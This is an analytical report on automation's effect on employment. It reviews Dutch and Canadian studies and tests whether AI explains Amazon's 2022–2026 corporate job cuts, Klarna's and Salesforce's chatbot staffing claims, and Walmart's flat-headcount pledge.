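A firm's headcount can hold steady while individual workers lose their jobs, so Bessen and colleagues followed the workers. They compared people at firms that were automating with people at firms that would have their own automation spike at least five years later. Both groups worked for the kind of firm that automates, so the difference between them should mostly reflect the automation. They matched workers by industry, year and past pay, and concentrated on those with at least three years at the firm. About 100,000 of these workers were at automating firms.

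These long-serving workers gradually became more likely to leave. Four years after the spike, 12.5 percent of those still at automating firms left within the year, compared with 8.8 percent at the other firms.

Average earnings fell by 1 percent of a year's pay in the year of the spike, and the annual loss grew to 3 percent four years later. The losses over the five years totaled about 10 percent of a year's pay, or €4,000. In the version published in 2025, Bessen and colleagues put the total at 9 percent. The average includes everyone who kept their job, so some of those who left must have lost far more.

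Nearly all of the loss came from time out of work, because daily pay for those in work barely changed. Unemployment and other benefits replaced only about 15 percent of the loss. Four years after the spike, the share of long-serving workers who had retired early was also 0.3 percentage points higher than the comparison group's 1.7 percent.

Researchers usually define a mass layoff as the loss of at least 30 percent of a firm's workforce at once, and many of the people affected earn less for years even after they find new jobs. *Automatic Reaction*, an earlier version of the Dutch study by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, concludes that automation displaces far fewer workers than mass layoffs do, and more gradually. Similarly, Edin, Evans and colleagues found that workers in occupations that declined over years or decades lost less than victims of mass layoffs, probably because some retired, others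 moved to different occupations and fewer people entered.

Still, the Dutch exits were more than ordinary attrition. Long-serving staff left faster than they would have if firms had only stopped replacing people who left, and they spent more time unemployed. Some of them probably didn't go by choice, though the data don't separate resignations from dismissals. Dutch employers face strict limits on dismissing permanent staff, so firms in the United States could move faster.

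Employees with less than three years at the firm showed no loss of income. They may have adapted more easily, or the firm may have hired them with the new technology in mind. The study could not measure the effect on people the firm never hired, who matter most in the warehouse pattern.

The newer robot data show a similar turnover of staff. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen found that existing workers' hours fell by about 1 to 2 percent after their firm imported robots, even though the firm's total hours rose, so new recruits must have supplied the extra hours. Hourly wages fell by about 5 percent for routine manual workers and rose by about 3.5 percent for everyone else. Much of that gap arose because robot buyers already employed higher earners in the jobs that robots don't do. Tracking the same individuals over time shrinks the gain for other workers to 1.5 percent and the loss for routine manual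 workers to about 1 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Storage firms and office-based industries

None of these studies covers warehouses alone. The closest is the Dutch spending survey, which has a category for transport and storage. Long-serving workers at automating firms in that category lost an average of about 1.3 percent of a year's pay annually over the five years, compared with 1.8 percent in manufacturing. The margin of error is too wide to tell whether the two industries differ.

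The same survey covers industries made up largely of office work. The estimated loss was about 1.5 percent a year in information and communication and about 2.2 percent in professional, scientific and technical services. Neither estimate differs clearly from the one for manufacturing. Automation made long-serving workers in both office industries more likely to leave. Firms in these two industries spent the largest shares of their costs on automation, at 0.85 and 1.02 percent respectively, compared with 0.36 percent in manufacturing.

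This is the best evidence in these studies that automation affects office-based firms much as it affects factories, but it is indirect. Bessen and colleagues could not see workers' occupations or which technology a firm had bought, so the people who left an engineering consultancy might have been draughtsmen, receptionists or drivers. Their data also end in 2016, before generative AI.

When the authors repeated the analysis for spikes in spending on computers and other hardware, they found no loss of earnings and no increase in departures. Users can program a computer for many purposes, so it may help staff do their jobs, whereas firms usually buy an automation system to do a particular task. Firms could use generative AI tools in either way, so spending on them does not by itself predict job losses.

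### Fewer managers in Canada

Canadian evidence is more directly relevant to office jobs because it separates managers from other staff. *The Robot Revolution* (Dixon, Hong and Wu, 2021) links records of robot imports to tax data and a workplace survey. As in the French and Dutch studies, total employment rose at firms that invested in robots. But the number of managers fell, and the remaining supervisors each had more people under them. Employment also fell in jobs that require a trade qualification or a two-year degree, but rose in jobs that require either less or more education.

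Estimates in a draft of *The Employment Consequences of Robots* imply that doubling a firm's stock of robots is associated with about 5 percent fewer managers and up to 1 percent more staff in total. Firms both hired fewer managers and lost more of those they had, and only the reduced hiring would count as avoided hires.

The authors argue that production needs less supervision because robots make fewer mistakes than people and don't slack off. Firms that bought robots also measured performance better and based more pay on individual results, which reduces the need for supervision too. Firms that invested more in robots gave a higher priority to quality but not to cutting labour costs, so they were not obviously trying to save on wages.

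In Canada, the managers who stayed lost authority. Decisions about training moved down to ordinary employees, and decisions about production technology moved up to owners or head office. If a firm were simply trimming its management, one might expect the remaining managers to have more to decide.

The evidence on managers is much more limited than the evidence on total employment. It comes from a survey of 3,981 workplaces between 2001 and 2006, only 48 of which adopted robots. The survey also defines managers broadly, from plant managers to the heads of accounting, personnel and marketing departments, and the results don't show which of these jobs were lost. If the explanation is right, most of the losses should have been close to the production line.

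Whether the same thing happens in offices depends on how much checking the automated work needs. A welding robot repeats the same weld thousands of times, so managers have less to inspect, but software that drafts a different contract each time may leave them with more to review.

In the Canadian firms, removing layers of management seems to have been one of automation's effects. It may therefore not always be a separate explanation for office job cuts, since a company could remove managers after automating the work below them.

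## Amazon's corporate job cuts, 2022 to 2026

Amazon cut about 30,000 office jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. Its executives mostly blamed too many layers of management, and managers were also the part of the workforce that shrank at Canadian firms with robots. But chief executive Andy Jassy had also told staff in June 2025 that AI would reduce the corporate workforce, and Amazon was spending heavily on data centres. Amazon could have cut the jobs because AI had taken over the work, to undo years of fast hiring, or to free up money for AI.

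### The rounds of cuts

Amazon's corporate staff are its office workers, such as software engineers, product managers, recruiters and lawyers. Their number tripled between 2017 and 2022, according to a report by The Information that GeekWire cites.

In November 2022 Amazon stopped adding corporate jobs. Two weeks later Jassy told staff that it would also eliminate some, because the economy was difficult and it had hired rapidly for several years. In January 2023 he put the total at just over 18,000 and said the cuts would give Amazon "a stronger cost structure". Amazon cut another 9,000 jobs in March 2023, according to Fortune (2025). For the next two and a half years it made only piecemeal cuts, for example in its podcast business.

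| Round | Corporate jobs cut | Where |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to March 2023 | 27,000 | First 18,000 mostly in Stores (the retail business) and human resources |
| October 2025 | 14,000 | Devices, advertising, Prime Video, human resources and AWS, among others |
| January 2026 | 16,000 | In Washington State, mostly product and engineering teams |
| March 2026 | At least 100 | Robotics |
| July 2026 | Not disclosed | The artificial general intelligence (AGI) group, which builds large AI models |
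| October 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | Mainly Stores, including customer service, seller support and retail engineering |
| December 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | Books, Kindle, Amazon Business and human resources |

The figures for the last two rounds come from news reports. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*, describes cuts in the United States, India and the United Kingdom. For December, EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) cites estimates of fewer than 1,000 jobs from Reuters and a few hundred from GeekWire.

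Amazon also makes job cuts too small to announce. GeekWire found 84 in Washington State, where the company has its headquarters, in a notice covering employees told of their layoffs from early November 2025 onward. It found another 57 in a notice covering May and early June 2026. The table therefore slightly understates the total.

Amazon had roughly 350,000 corporate employees in October 2025, and the two large rounds of cuts that followed totaled 30,000 jobs, or 8.6 percent of that workforce. eSeller365's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy Releases Statement on 18,000+ Job Cuts* gives a figure of about 300,000 corporate employees for January 2023. If both figures are right, the corporate workforce grew by 50,000 between those dates despite the cuts in between, and losing 30,000 would still leave it above the 2023 level. However, both are round numbers from the press and may not count the same people,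 so the overall change in the workforce is much less certain than the size of the cuts.

### What the executives said

Jassy wrote in his June 2025 memo that Amazon would need fewer people in some of today's jobs and more in other kinds. He said it was hard to know where this would end up, but he expected that over the next few years "this will reduce our total corporate workforce" because of efficiency gains from using AI throughout the company. Soon afterwards, he repeated on CNBC that fewer people would be needed in automated jobs, according to Fortune (2025).

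Four months after the memo, Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, announced the 14,000 cuts. She described them as "further reducing bureaucracy, removing layers, and shifting resources" towards the company's biggest bets. To explain why Amazon would cut jobs while it was doing well, she wrote that AI lets companies innovate faster, so Amazon needed to be "organized more leanly", but she did not write that AI had taken over anyone's work.

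Two days later Jassy told analysts that the decision was "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least". He attributed it to culture. A company that grows as fast as Amazon did, he said, ends up with more people and "a lot more layers", which take decisions away from the people who do the work (Axios, *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI*, 2025).

Galetti used the same language about layers when Amazon (2026) announced the 16,000 cuts in January, but this time she didn't mention AI. She said some teams had finished reorganising in October and others only in January. Reuters had reported in October, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Amazon will cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in AI push*, that Amazon planned to cut as many as 30,000 jobs. The two rounds therefore look like one decision carried out in two stages. Galetti also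 said Amazon did not plan "broad reductions every few months", and the later rounds have been narrow.

Amazon gave either more specific reasons for those cuts or hardly any. The head of the robotics unit called its cuts "difficult but necessary" (Thubron, *Amazon's latest round of layoffs hits its robotics unit*). When Amazon cut jobs in its AGI group in July, a spokesperson told Millward that it was "sharpening" its focus (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*). In December the company again denied that AI was behind the cuts (Grace L., 2026, *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame*).

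Galetti's note and Jassy's denial conflict less than the headlines suggested. Both can be true, because AI can be a reason to want a faster, flatter company without doing the work of the people who leave. Jassy's "not right now" is also consistent with his June forecast. If he meant it literally, the reductions from AI had yet to come when Amazon announced the first 14,000 cuts, and would add to them.

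"Not really financially driven" is harder to reconcile with Galetti's "shifting resources", because moving money from some teams to bigger bets is a financial decision, even at a company in no financial trouble. Jassy's view of the hiring spree also seems to have changed. He defended it in late 2022, according to *Amazon plans to lay off more than 10,000 workers* (Bove, 2022), but three years later he traced the excess layers to the same years of growth.

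The jobs Amazon cut are better evidence than its explanation for cutting them, because it has reasons both to overstate and to understate the role of AI. It sells AI tools to other companies, so it would gain from being seen to save labour with them. But on the day of the October 2025 announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, to answer for the jobs that automation might eliminate, and a company under that sort of pressure might prefer to attribute its cuts to culture.

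### Whether AI took over the work

If AI replaced these workers, the cuts should be concentrated in jobs whose tasks Amazon's new systems can do. The most detailed public evidence is Amazon's layoff notices to Washington State, which list job titles. The two large rounds eliminated 4,501 jobs in the state, 15 percent of the worldwide total. Amazon has more than 50,000 corporate workers in the Seattle region, so the area lost roughly the same share of its office jobs as the rest of the company.

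GeekWire counted more than 600 software engineers among the 2,303 job cuts in Amazon's October 2025 notice. Amazon had launched its own AI coding tool, Kiro, three months earlier. GeekWire found that software jobs were again the largest group in January 2026, and that more than half of the 2,198 cuts were in product and engineering teams.

Writing code is one of the things AI does best, so unusually heavy cuts among engineers would suggest automation. The notices don't show whether the cuts were unusually heavy, because they don't give the number of engineers who stayed. A quarter of the jobs cut would be a disproportionately large share if engineers made up a tenth of Amazon's office staff in the state, but a disproportionately small one if they made up 40 percent. The October list also included recruiters, marketers and lawyers, and its legal, tax and advertising sales jobs were largely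 missing from the January list. Changes in what AI can do don't seem to explain that difference, which looks more like the result of teams finishing their reorganisations at different times, as Galetti said.

Cuts to recruiting are weak evidence too. A company that plans to hire fewer people needs fewer recruiters, whatever its reason for hiring less.

The Stores round of October 2026 is the cut that best matches a deployed AI system. *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026) lists customer service and support for outside sellers among the affected teams. Jassy said in his June 2025 memo that Amazon had rebuilt its customer service chatbot with generative AI, and that nearly half a million sellers were using AI tools to create product pages. These tools could reduce the number of questions that reach staff, but Amazon hasn't published how many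 enquiries the chatbot settles or how many people answered them before and after the rebuild. The round was also small, and it included engineers.

Amazon cut people who build automation in its robotics and AGI teams. The robotics cuts came weeks after the company gave up on its Blue Jay project, which is enough to explain at least some of them.

Official disclosures don't help much in establishing whether automation caused the cuts. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers that file layoff notices to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. An employer that ticks it should also name the technology, according to The National Law Review. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies, including Amazon, had filed notices by February 2026 and none had ticked the box. Amazon's filing agrees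 with Jassy's denial but isn't independent evidence, because both came from the company. In *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), an employment lawyer says employers still lack clear guidance on what counts and whether they have to answer. From July 2027, California will require employers to disclose layoffs caused by AI. Giella lists three states with such rules, and Washington State is not one of them.

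The cuts might also come first and push the remaining staff to use AI. McClain, a worker who lost his job in the October round, told OPB that he saw the cuts as "a forcing mechanism", since the company expects the remaining staff to become more efficient by using AI (*Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force*, 2026). Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, has said that many companies are holding headcount down in the hope of managing with fewer people. If Amazon did the same, Jassy could truthfully say that the cuts were not AI-driven yet, even though expectations about AI had influenced their size. The test would be whether Amazon later has to rehire for the same work.

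### Undoing overhiring and removing layers

Overhiring explains the cuts of 2022 and 2023 well. They began soon after a period of very fast growth, as Jassy said at the time. They also began the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so generative AI could hardly have been doing the work of the 27,000 people Amazon laid off.

Pandemic overhiring explains the later cuts less well. News reports in October 2025 still mentioned pandemic hiring, but Amazon had stopped adding corporate jobs almost three years earlier and had already made one large round of cuts. Either those cuts were too small or Amazon later overhired again. The rise from about 300,000 to 350,000 corporate staff would suggest that it overhired again, if those figures are comparable. But Bloomberg reported that Jassy had told colleagues parts of the company were still "unwieldy" despite the earlier layoffs. Del Rey (2025) similarly describes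 Jassy as having inherited a bloated company from Bezos.

Amazon's sales were 13 percent higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and its cloud computing business was growing at its fastest rate since 2022, so falling demand can't explain the job cuts.

Removing layers of management can eliminate many jobs without any new technology. If every manager in an organisation with 10,000 front-line staff has five direct reports, the organisation needs 2,000 managers for the front line, 400 to manage those 2,000, and so on up to the top, about 2,500 in all. If each manager has eight direct reports, it needs about 1,430. Total staff falls by almost 9 percent, close to the share that Amazon cut.

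Removing layers of management accounts for only part of Amazon's 30,000 job cuts, since nearly all the jobs cut that way would have been managers' jobs. In the October notice, GeekWire counted more than 500 manager-level titles, a little over a fifth of the total. In January it found a significant number of "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" roles in the software and product teams, so management clearly was a target. For the rest of the cuts, Amazon must have decided that it could do without certain teams or projects, or could run them with fewer people.

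The same numbers count against the claim that AI replaced Amazon's middle managers. *Everyone thinks AI is replacing factory workers* (Roytburg, 2025) describes all 14,000 people in the October round as middle managers, which the Washington notice contradicts. Roytburg plausibly suggests that generative AI could let each manager supervise more people, because it can summarise meetings, draft memos and write status reports, which take up much of a manager's day. She concedes that it is unclear whether Amazon made this calculation. Jassy argued that the extra managers were slowing everyone down, which would have been a reason to want fewer of them with or without AI.

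### Freeing cash for data centres

Some observers saw the cuts as a way to pay for AI. The Washington Examiner headlined its story on the January round *Amazon employees face layoffs as company frees up cash for AI spending*. No Amazon executive has said so openly, as Mark Zuckerberg did at Meta, but the company's spending gives it a similar motive.

In October 2025, Amazon expected to make about $118 billion of capital investments that year, much of it for AI and cloud computing. By March 2026, it planned to invest $200 billion that year, and by October the plan was about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). In the twelve months to September 2026, Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion in cash, and it spent about $211 billion on property and equipment. Its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after those purchases,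 was minus $42.4 billion. Spending on property and equipment was $94.8 billion higher than in the previous twelve months, when free cash flow was $14.8 billion.

Job cuts on this scale can't fund such an increase. Cutting 30,000 jobs would save $94.8 billion a year only if each job cost Amazon about $3.2 million a year. Even cutting all 350,000 corporate jobs would save that much only if they cost an average of more than $270,000 each per year.

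The timing also doesn't fit well with the idea that Amazon cut jobs to pay for data centres. It made its large cuts when its free cash flow was positive or had only recently turned negative, and the rounds became much smaller as its cash position worsened in 2026. Amazon could have cut early because it knew what it was about to spend, but if it needed the payroll savings, the pressure to cut would probably have grown during the year.

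Cutting office jobs could still offset much of the effect of one year's extra investment on profit, even though it would cover little of the cash spent. Equipment reduces cash as soon as a company pays for it, but it reduces reported profit gradually over the equipment's useful life. Under the rough assumptions that the extra $94.8 billion of purchases lasts ten years on average and that each eliminated job cost $200,000 a year, the purchases would lower annual profit by about $9.5 billion and the job cuts would raise it by $6 billion.

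Amazon's operating margin, the share of sales left after operating costs, reached a record 13.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 9.7 percent a year earlier. Job cuts can explain only a small part of the increase. At $200,000 a year per job, they would save $1.5 billion a quarter, or about 0.7 percent of sales. The cloud business accounted for $6.4 billion of the $10.7 billion increase in operating income. Amazon had also charged $1.8 billion of severance costs to the 2025 quarter, which makes the increase look larger.

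With a record margin, Amazon wasn't losing money on its operations and didn't have to cut jobs to survive. It chose to spend more cash than it earned and, at the same time, to employ fewer people in some teams.

### Dismissals instead of attrition

Amazon planned to reduce the workforce at its Stone Mountain warehouse through resignations. In its offices, it instead cut jobs, gave most of the affected employees 90 days to find another position inside the company, and offered severance pay to those who didn't. Some found one, so the number of people who left is lower than the number of jobs cut.

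Layoffs were an expensive way to shrink. The $1.8 billion charge comes to about $129,000 for each of the 14,000 jobs in the October round, or $60,000 each if it also covered the January round. Attrition would have cost much less and could have been fairly quick. If a tenth of the corporate staff left each year and Amazon replaced nobody, it would have 30,000 fewer people after about 10 months, or after about 21 months if only a twentieth left each year.

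Waiting for resignations would have reduced Amazon's headcount, but not in the specific teams or management layers that executives wanted to remove. A complete hiring freeze would have stopped the company from recruiting for its top priorities. Galetti said in both notes that Amazon would keep hiring in strategic areas. In May 2026 it still had more job openings than any other company in Washington State, according to OPB (2026), while openings at Microsoft had fallen by 46 percent. This looks more like replacing some kinds of staff with others than growing without hiring, though the number of openings doesn't show how many more there would have been without AI.

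Amazon's offices resemble its warehouses in that output grew while the company cut jobs. Sales rose 12 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and cloud sales rose 39 percent. For its warehouses, Amazon had estimated how many hires robots would let it avoid and how much they would save on each item, but no comparable estimate for office work has become public. Nobody outside the company can match any of the 30,000 eliminated jobs to a task that software now does. Jassy forecast a smaller corporate workforce but gave no figure.

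## Klarna, Salesforce and Walmart: automated support and frozen headcount

The Swedish payments company Klarna and the American software company Salesforce have published figures on how many customer enquiries their chatbots settle, and have claimed that they no longer need a certain number of support workers. Amazon hasn't published how many enquiries its chatbot settles.

Customer support is the office work most like warehouse work. Enquiries are easy to count, many customers ask the same few questions, and support centres tend to lose staff quickly. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says that boards increasingly tell managers to automate "vast swathes of customer service jobs", because companies see support as a cost and employ so many people in it (Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times, 2026).

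In 2025 Walmart, the world's largest retailer, said it would keep its workforce at about 2.1 million for three years. The plan covers its offices as well as its shops. If sales keep growing, Walmart has in effect announced that it will grow without adding staff.

### Klarna's own staff

Klarna lets shoppers pay later or in instalments. The table combines figures from Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* with year-end staff numbers for 2022 to 2024 from its stock market filing, as reported by Banking Dive. Net operating income is roughly a bank's revenue minus the interest it pays out.

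| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average staff (full-time equivalents) | 4,789 | 6,011 | 4,972 | 3,778 | 3,028 |
| Employees at year end | – | 5,527 | 4,352 | 3,422 | 2,795 |
| Net operating income (SEK billion) | 13.9 | 16.7 | 20.6 | 25.7 | 28.1 |
| Income per average employee (SEK million) | 2.9 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9.3 |

Klarna told investors that revenue per employee had reached $1.24 million, 3.6 times the 2022 figure. Starting from 2022 makes the increase look larger, because income per employee fell that year. Average staff grew 26 percent and income only 20 percent, which is consistent with overhiring. Measured from 2021, income per employee still roughly tripled, far more than a correction for overhiring can explain. Excluding gains from selling businesses in 2024 and 2025 changes the result only slightly.

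The value of purchases made through Klarna is a better measure of how much work its staff do than income is. That value rose 16 percent in 2025 while average staff fell 20 percent, so purchases per employee rose 44 percent. Interest income rose 29 percent that year, partly because Klarna made more of its longer loans, which earn more interest without needing many more people.

Klarna has shrunk mostly by not replacing people who leave. According to heise online's *Payment service provider Klarna has not been hiring for a year*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said in late 2024 that the company had stopped hiring a year earlier and had lost about 22 percent of its staff since. In 2025, 740 employees left, 22 percent of those there at the start of the year, but Klarna still hired some people. The change in headcount implies between 110 and 170 recruits, depending on which of two slightly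 different starting figures in its annual report is used. Klarna therefore replaced at most about one in four of those who left. The report doesn't separate resignations from dismissals, but if most of the 740 left by choice, Klarna used the method Amazon planned to use at Stone Mountain.

In 2024 Siemiatkowski spoke of shrinking Klarna further, to about 2,000 employees, but gave no deadline, according to Fortune (2024). If people kept leaving at the 2025 rate and Klarna replaced nobody, it would reach that number in the spring of 2027.

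The hiring freeze changed the age mix of Klarna's workforce. The number of employees aged 30 or under fell by 39 percent in 2025, from 775 to 474, while the number aged 31 to 50 fell by 13 percent. Younger age groups shrink fastest whenever hiring stops, as in the imaginary occupation described by Iscenko and Curto Millet, so these figures don't show that AI took over junior work in particular.

The number of managers at Klarna also fell, from 1,032 to 732 by the end of 2025. Klarna counts everyone in a leading position as a manager. Managers made up 30 percent of the staff but nearly half of the net reduction. Some former managers may have stayed on without the title, but Klarna was still removing layers of management while adopting AI, much as Amazon did.

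In its stock market filing, Klarna attributes the shrinkage to a "strategic decision to reduce our overall headcount", using AI for efficiency and concentrating on what matters to the business. The filing doesn't specify how much of the shrinkage was due to AI. Klarna had an obvious other motive for the early cuts, since it made a net loss of SEK 10.4 billion in 2022. It ended that year with fewer staff than its average for the year, so it was probably shrinking before ChatGPT was released.

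Klarna's headcount fell 38 percent in the two years to the end of 2024. Siemiatkowski said at the time that only about 200 of the remaining 3,400 or so employees used AI for their core work, according to Fortune (2024). That makes it hard to believe that AI explains most of the fall up to then, although software can also do a job without an employee operating it. AI is a more plausible explanation for the further 18 percent fall in 2025, when Klarna's losses were much smaller and its business was growing.

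Despite the savings on staff, Klarna's operating expenses before credit losses rose 4 percent that year, mainly because of exchange rates and an increase of about SEK 600 million in share-based pay. That increase may reflect Siemiatkowski's promise to give employees part of the gains from AI through faster pay rises. But Klarna also listed on the New York Stock Exchange in September 2025, and companies often give staff more shares around a listing.

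### The agents who never worked for Klarna

Klarna made its best-known claim about AI in February 2024, when it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna expected the assistant to improve its results by $40 million that year, according to Fortune (2024).

Klarna outsources customer service, and its annual report describes the people who do it as "not part of Klarna's workforce". The fall from 5,527 employees to 2,795 therefore can't include their jobs. If the assistant eliminated jobs, most were at the call centre companies Klarna hires, which could have moved some of the agents to other clients. Amazon's headcount also leaves out contract delivery drivers.

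The figure of 700 is a conversion from chats into workers. If two-thirds of the chats equal the work of 700 agents, all the chats would have needed about 1,050, assuming the assistant's chats would have taken people as long as the rest. But the assistant probably gets the easier chats, which an agent could finish faster, and some customers may ask a chatbot things they would never have waited in a queue to ask. Either would make 700 too high as a count of agents no longer needed.

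In November 2025 Klarna raised the figure to 853 agents and put the savings at about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). The agent figure rose 22 percent, while Klarna's active customers grew 28 percent during 2025, so the assistant's workload may have grown only because the business did, without the assistant taking over a larger share of enquiries.

Klarna's accounts offer a partial check on the savings. Fintech Takes reports that customer service and operations costs fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The assistant was launched in February 2024, so the larger reduction came before it. Klarna's claim could still be right. If the assistant saved $40 million in 2024, costs without it would have been about $243 million, almost the same as in 2023, which is plausible for a company with growing sales. But Klarna had cut $47 million in 2023 without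 the assistant, and if it could have kept cutting costs that way, the assistant saved less than $40 million.

### Klarna's retreat from chatbots

In 2025 Siemiatkowski admitted that the quality of customer service had suffered because Klarna had focused too much on cost, and the company began hiring human agents again. By the time it listed its shares in September, its executives were talking less about savings. Finance chief Niclas Neglen said that AI was "definitely not just a cost play" and would help Klarna serve consumers and merchants better, according to *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025), a Reuters report published by The Star.

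The admission weakens Klarna's claim at launch that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. Klarna measures satisfaction by surveying people after they contact support, and those who give up may never answer. A company can therefore have good scores despite poor service, particularly if the hardest cases are the ones that go wrong.

Klarna changed course less than many headlines suggested. Its estimate of the assistant's work rose to the equivalent of 853 agents after the admission, and its number of employees kept falling until the end of the year. Customers can now ask for a person directly or request a call back. If the new agents work for contractors, they will not appear in Klarna's headcount, as the old ones didn't. Klarna therefore seems to have restored access to people for the cases that need them, while software continued to handle the routine ones.

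By Klarna's own count, its quarterly revenue doubled between late 2022 and late 2025 while operating expenses fell by 8 percent. But Klarna's *Q2 2026 Earnings Release* (2026) shows operating costs 16 percent higher than a year earlier, with purchases up 18 percent and revenue up 27 percent. Revenue growth slowed to 12 percent in the third quarter, according to Retail-News' *Payment* (2026), and quarterly revenue reached $1.01 billion, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026). Operating costs include much besides wages, so the increase is not evidence of rehiring, but it does suggest that Klarna can no longer double its revenue while spending less.

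### Salesforce's 4,000 support jobs

Salesforce sells software that companies use to manage their dealings with customers, including Agentforce, a system of AI agents that can answer support questions. It began using Agentforce on its own help website in early 2025. In late August 2025, chief executive Marc Benioff said on a podcast that he had reduced his support staff "from 9,000 heads to about 5,000, because I need less heads". Mitchell (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*, adds that Benioff reported nearly identical satisfaction scores for the software and the staff.

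The conversation counts allow a rough calculation of output per worker. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* reports that AI agents handled about 1.5 million conversations and people handled another 1.5 million over the same period. If 9,000 employees had handled all 3 million, each would have averaged about 333. The remaining 5,000 averaged about 300, so people did not become faster, though they may have been left with harder cases. Including the AI's conversations, the support operation handled 600 per employee, an increase of 80 percent.

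This increase is based on the assumption that every conversation with the AI replaced one with a person. Salesforce later reported that Agentforce had handled 2.6 million conversations and resolved 63 percent of them. At that rate, the AI would have resolved 945,000 of the earlier 1.5 million. Suppose customers took the other 555,000 enquiries to a human agent. These would also be counted among the 1.5 million conversations that people handled, leaving about 2.45 million separate enquiries, of which the AI resolved 39 percent. At the old rate of work, Salesforce would then have needed about 5,500 support staff instead of 9,000, close to Benioff's 5,000.

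However, Agentforce answers questions on a website where customers could already look up answers themselves. If half of the enquiries it resolved would never have reached an employee, Salesforce would still have needed about 6,800 people. AI would then account for 2,200 of the 4,000 jobs, and the other 1,800 would need another explanation. Salesforce could settle the matter by publishing the number of cases its staff handled each month before and after the launch.

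Salesforce described the reduction more gently than Benioff did. According to KTVU's *Salesforce cut 4,000 jobs due to AI, CEO Marc Benioff says*, a spokesperson said that support cases had declined and that the company no longer needed to "actively backfill" support engineer roles, meaning replace people who left. The spokesperson also said it had moved hundreds of employees into professional services, sales and customer success. Salesforce was therefore describing attrition and transfers, while the headlines described 4,000 people losing their jobs.

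Attrition and transfers could account for the whole reduction only if they were unusually fast. "Hundreds" presumably means fewer than 1,000, which leaves more than 3,000 jobs to account for. Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce* puts the reduction within eight months. Losing 3,000 of 9,000 people in that time requires annual turnover of about 45 percent. Some call centres lose staff that quickly, but that rate would be surprising among support engineers at a large software company. Salesforce probably dismissed some people as well, or the 9,000 included contractors. KTVU reported in February 2025 that the company would cut 1,000 jobs while hiring for AI roles, and some of those cuts may have been in support.

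The company's total headcount doesn't settle this either. Salesforce had more than 76,400 employees in January 2025, so 4,000 support jobs were about 5 percent of the total. Transfers don't change the total, and new sales hires could offset the rest of the reduction. Salesforce now describes its experience under the heading "Reshaping, Not Reducing", and says it has redeployed hundreds of support engineers to fast-growing areas while leaving other positions unfilled. Both descriptions fit the support department, at least, since it shrank and some of its staff moved to other jobs in the company.

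Benioff has a commercial reason to make the number large, because every support job that Agentforce replaces at Salesforce helps sell it to other companies. In an August 2026 Financial Times article, Leggett cited the 4,000 jobs as an example of automation already affecting customer service, while Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, said she didn't find the big layoff announcements credible. But she thought AI was enabling much of the decline in hiring, because people can do a little more with less. Salesforce's statement about backfilling is closer to Simon's account than Benioff's remark is.

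### Walmart's promise of a flat workforce

In September 2025, Walmart's chief people officer, Donna Morris, said the company planned to keep about 2.1 million workers worldwide over the next three years, although the mix of jobs would change (Fortune, 2025). John Furner, who then ran the US business, with its 1.6 million employees, expected to have "roughly the same number of people" in two, three or five years (Wahba, 2025, *Why Walmart's U.S. CEO says staffing levels will remain steady*).

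Walmart's target of a flat workforce with growing sales is the same one Amazon's executives gave their board, but Walmart announced it and presented it as good news for employees. If sales grow 4 percent a year, they would be 12.5 percent higher after three years, and at today's sales per worker Walmart would need about 260,000 more people. If prices rise 2.5 percent a year, most of that growth is inflation, and the number of avoided hires falls to about 94,000. It would be lower still if busier stores don't need proportionally more staff.

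AI would account for only some of these avoided hires, because a retailer can also serve more customers per employee by automating warehouses or moving sales online. Walmart hasn't published a forecast of its staffing without AI. Then-chief executive Doug McMillon expected AI to create as many jobs as it replaced if workers were trained for them, according to Axios' *Walmart CEO on AI* (2025). One new job is the "agent builder", who makes AI tools for Walmart's merchants. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, he predicted that new tasks would offset displacement within a single company.

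Walmart's promise offers little protection to office workers. The company expects to keep people in roles that deal directly with customers, according to Fortune (2025), which leaves its offices more open to change. Stocktwits' *Walmart US Chief Pledges To Keep Headcount Steady* reports that Walmart cut 1,500 jobs in May 2025, a few months before the announcement, mostly in technology, advertising and US e-commerce fulfilment. These were less than 0.1 percent of its workforce. A total of "about 2.1 million" could mean 2.05 to 2.15 million, a range of 100,000, which is more than three times the number of office jobs Amazon cut in its two largest recent rounds. Walmart could therefore shrink its offices considerably, hire a few more people in its shops and still keep its promise.

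Walmart has not changed its position so far. Furner became chief executive in early 2026, and Fortune (2026) again reported that he expected the workforce to stay steady. In June, according to Fortune (2026), executives repeated that technology would improve jobs without sharply reducing headcount, and by then every US employee could take a certificate course in using OpenAI's tools. Walmart has an incentive to reassure its employees because it needs their help to introduce the technology, whereas Klarna and Salesforce stood to gain from impressive numbers.

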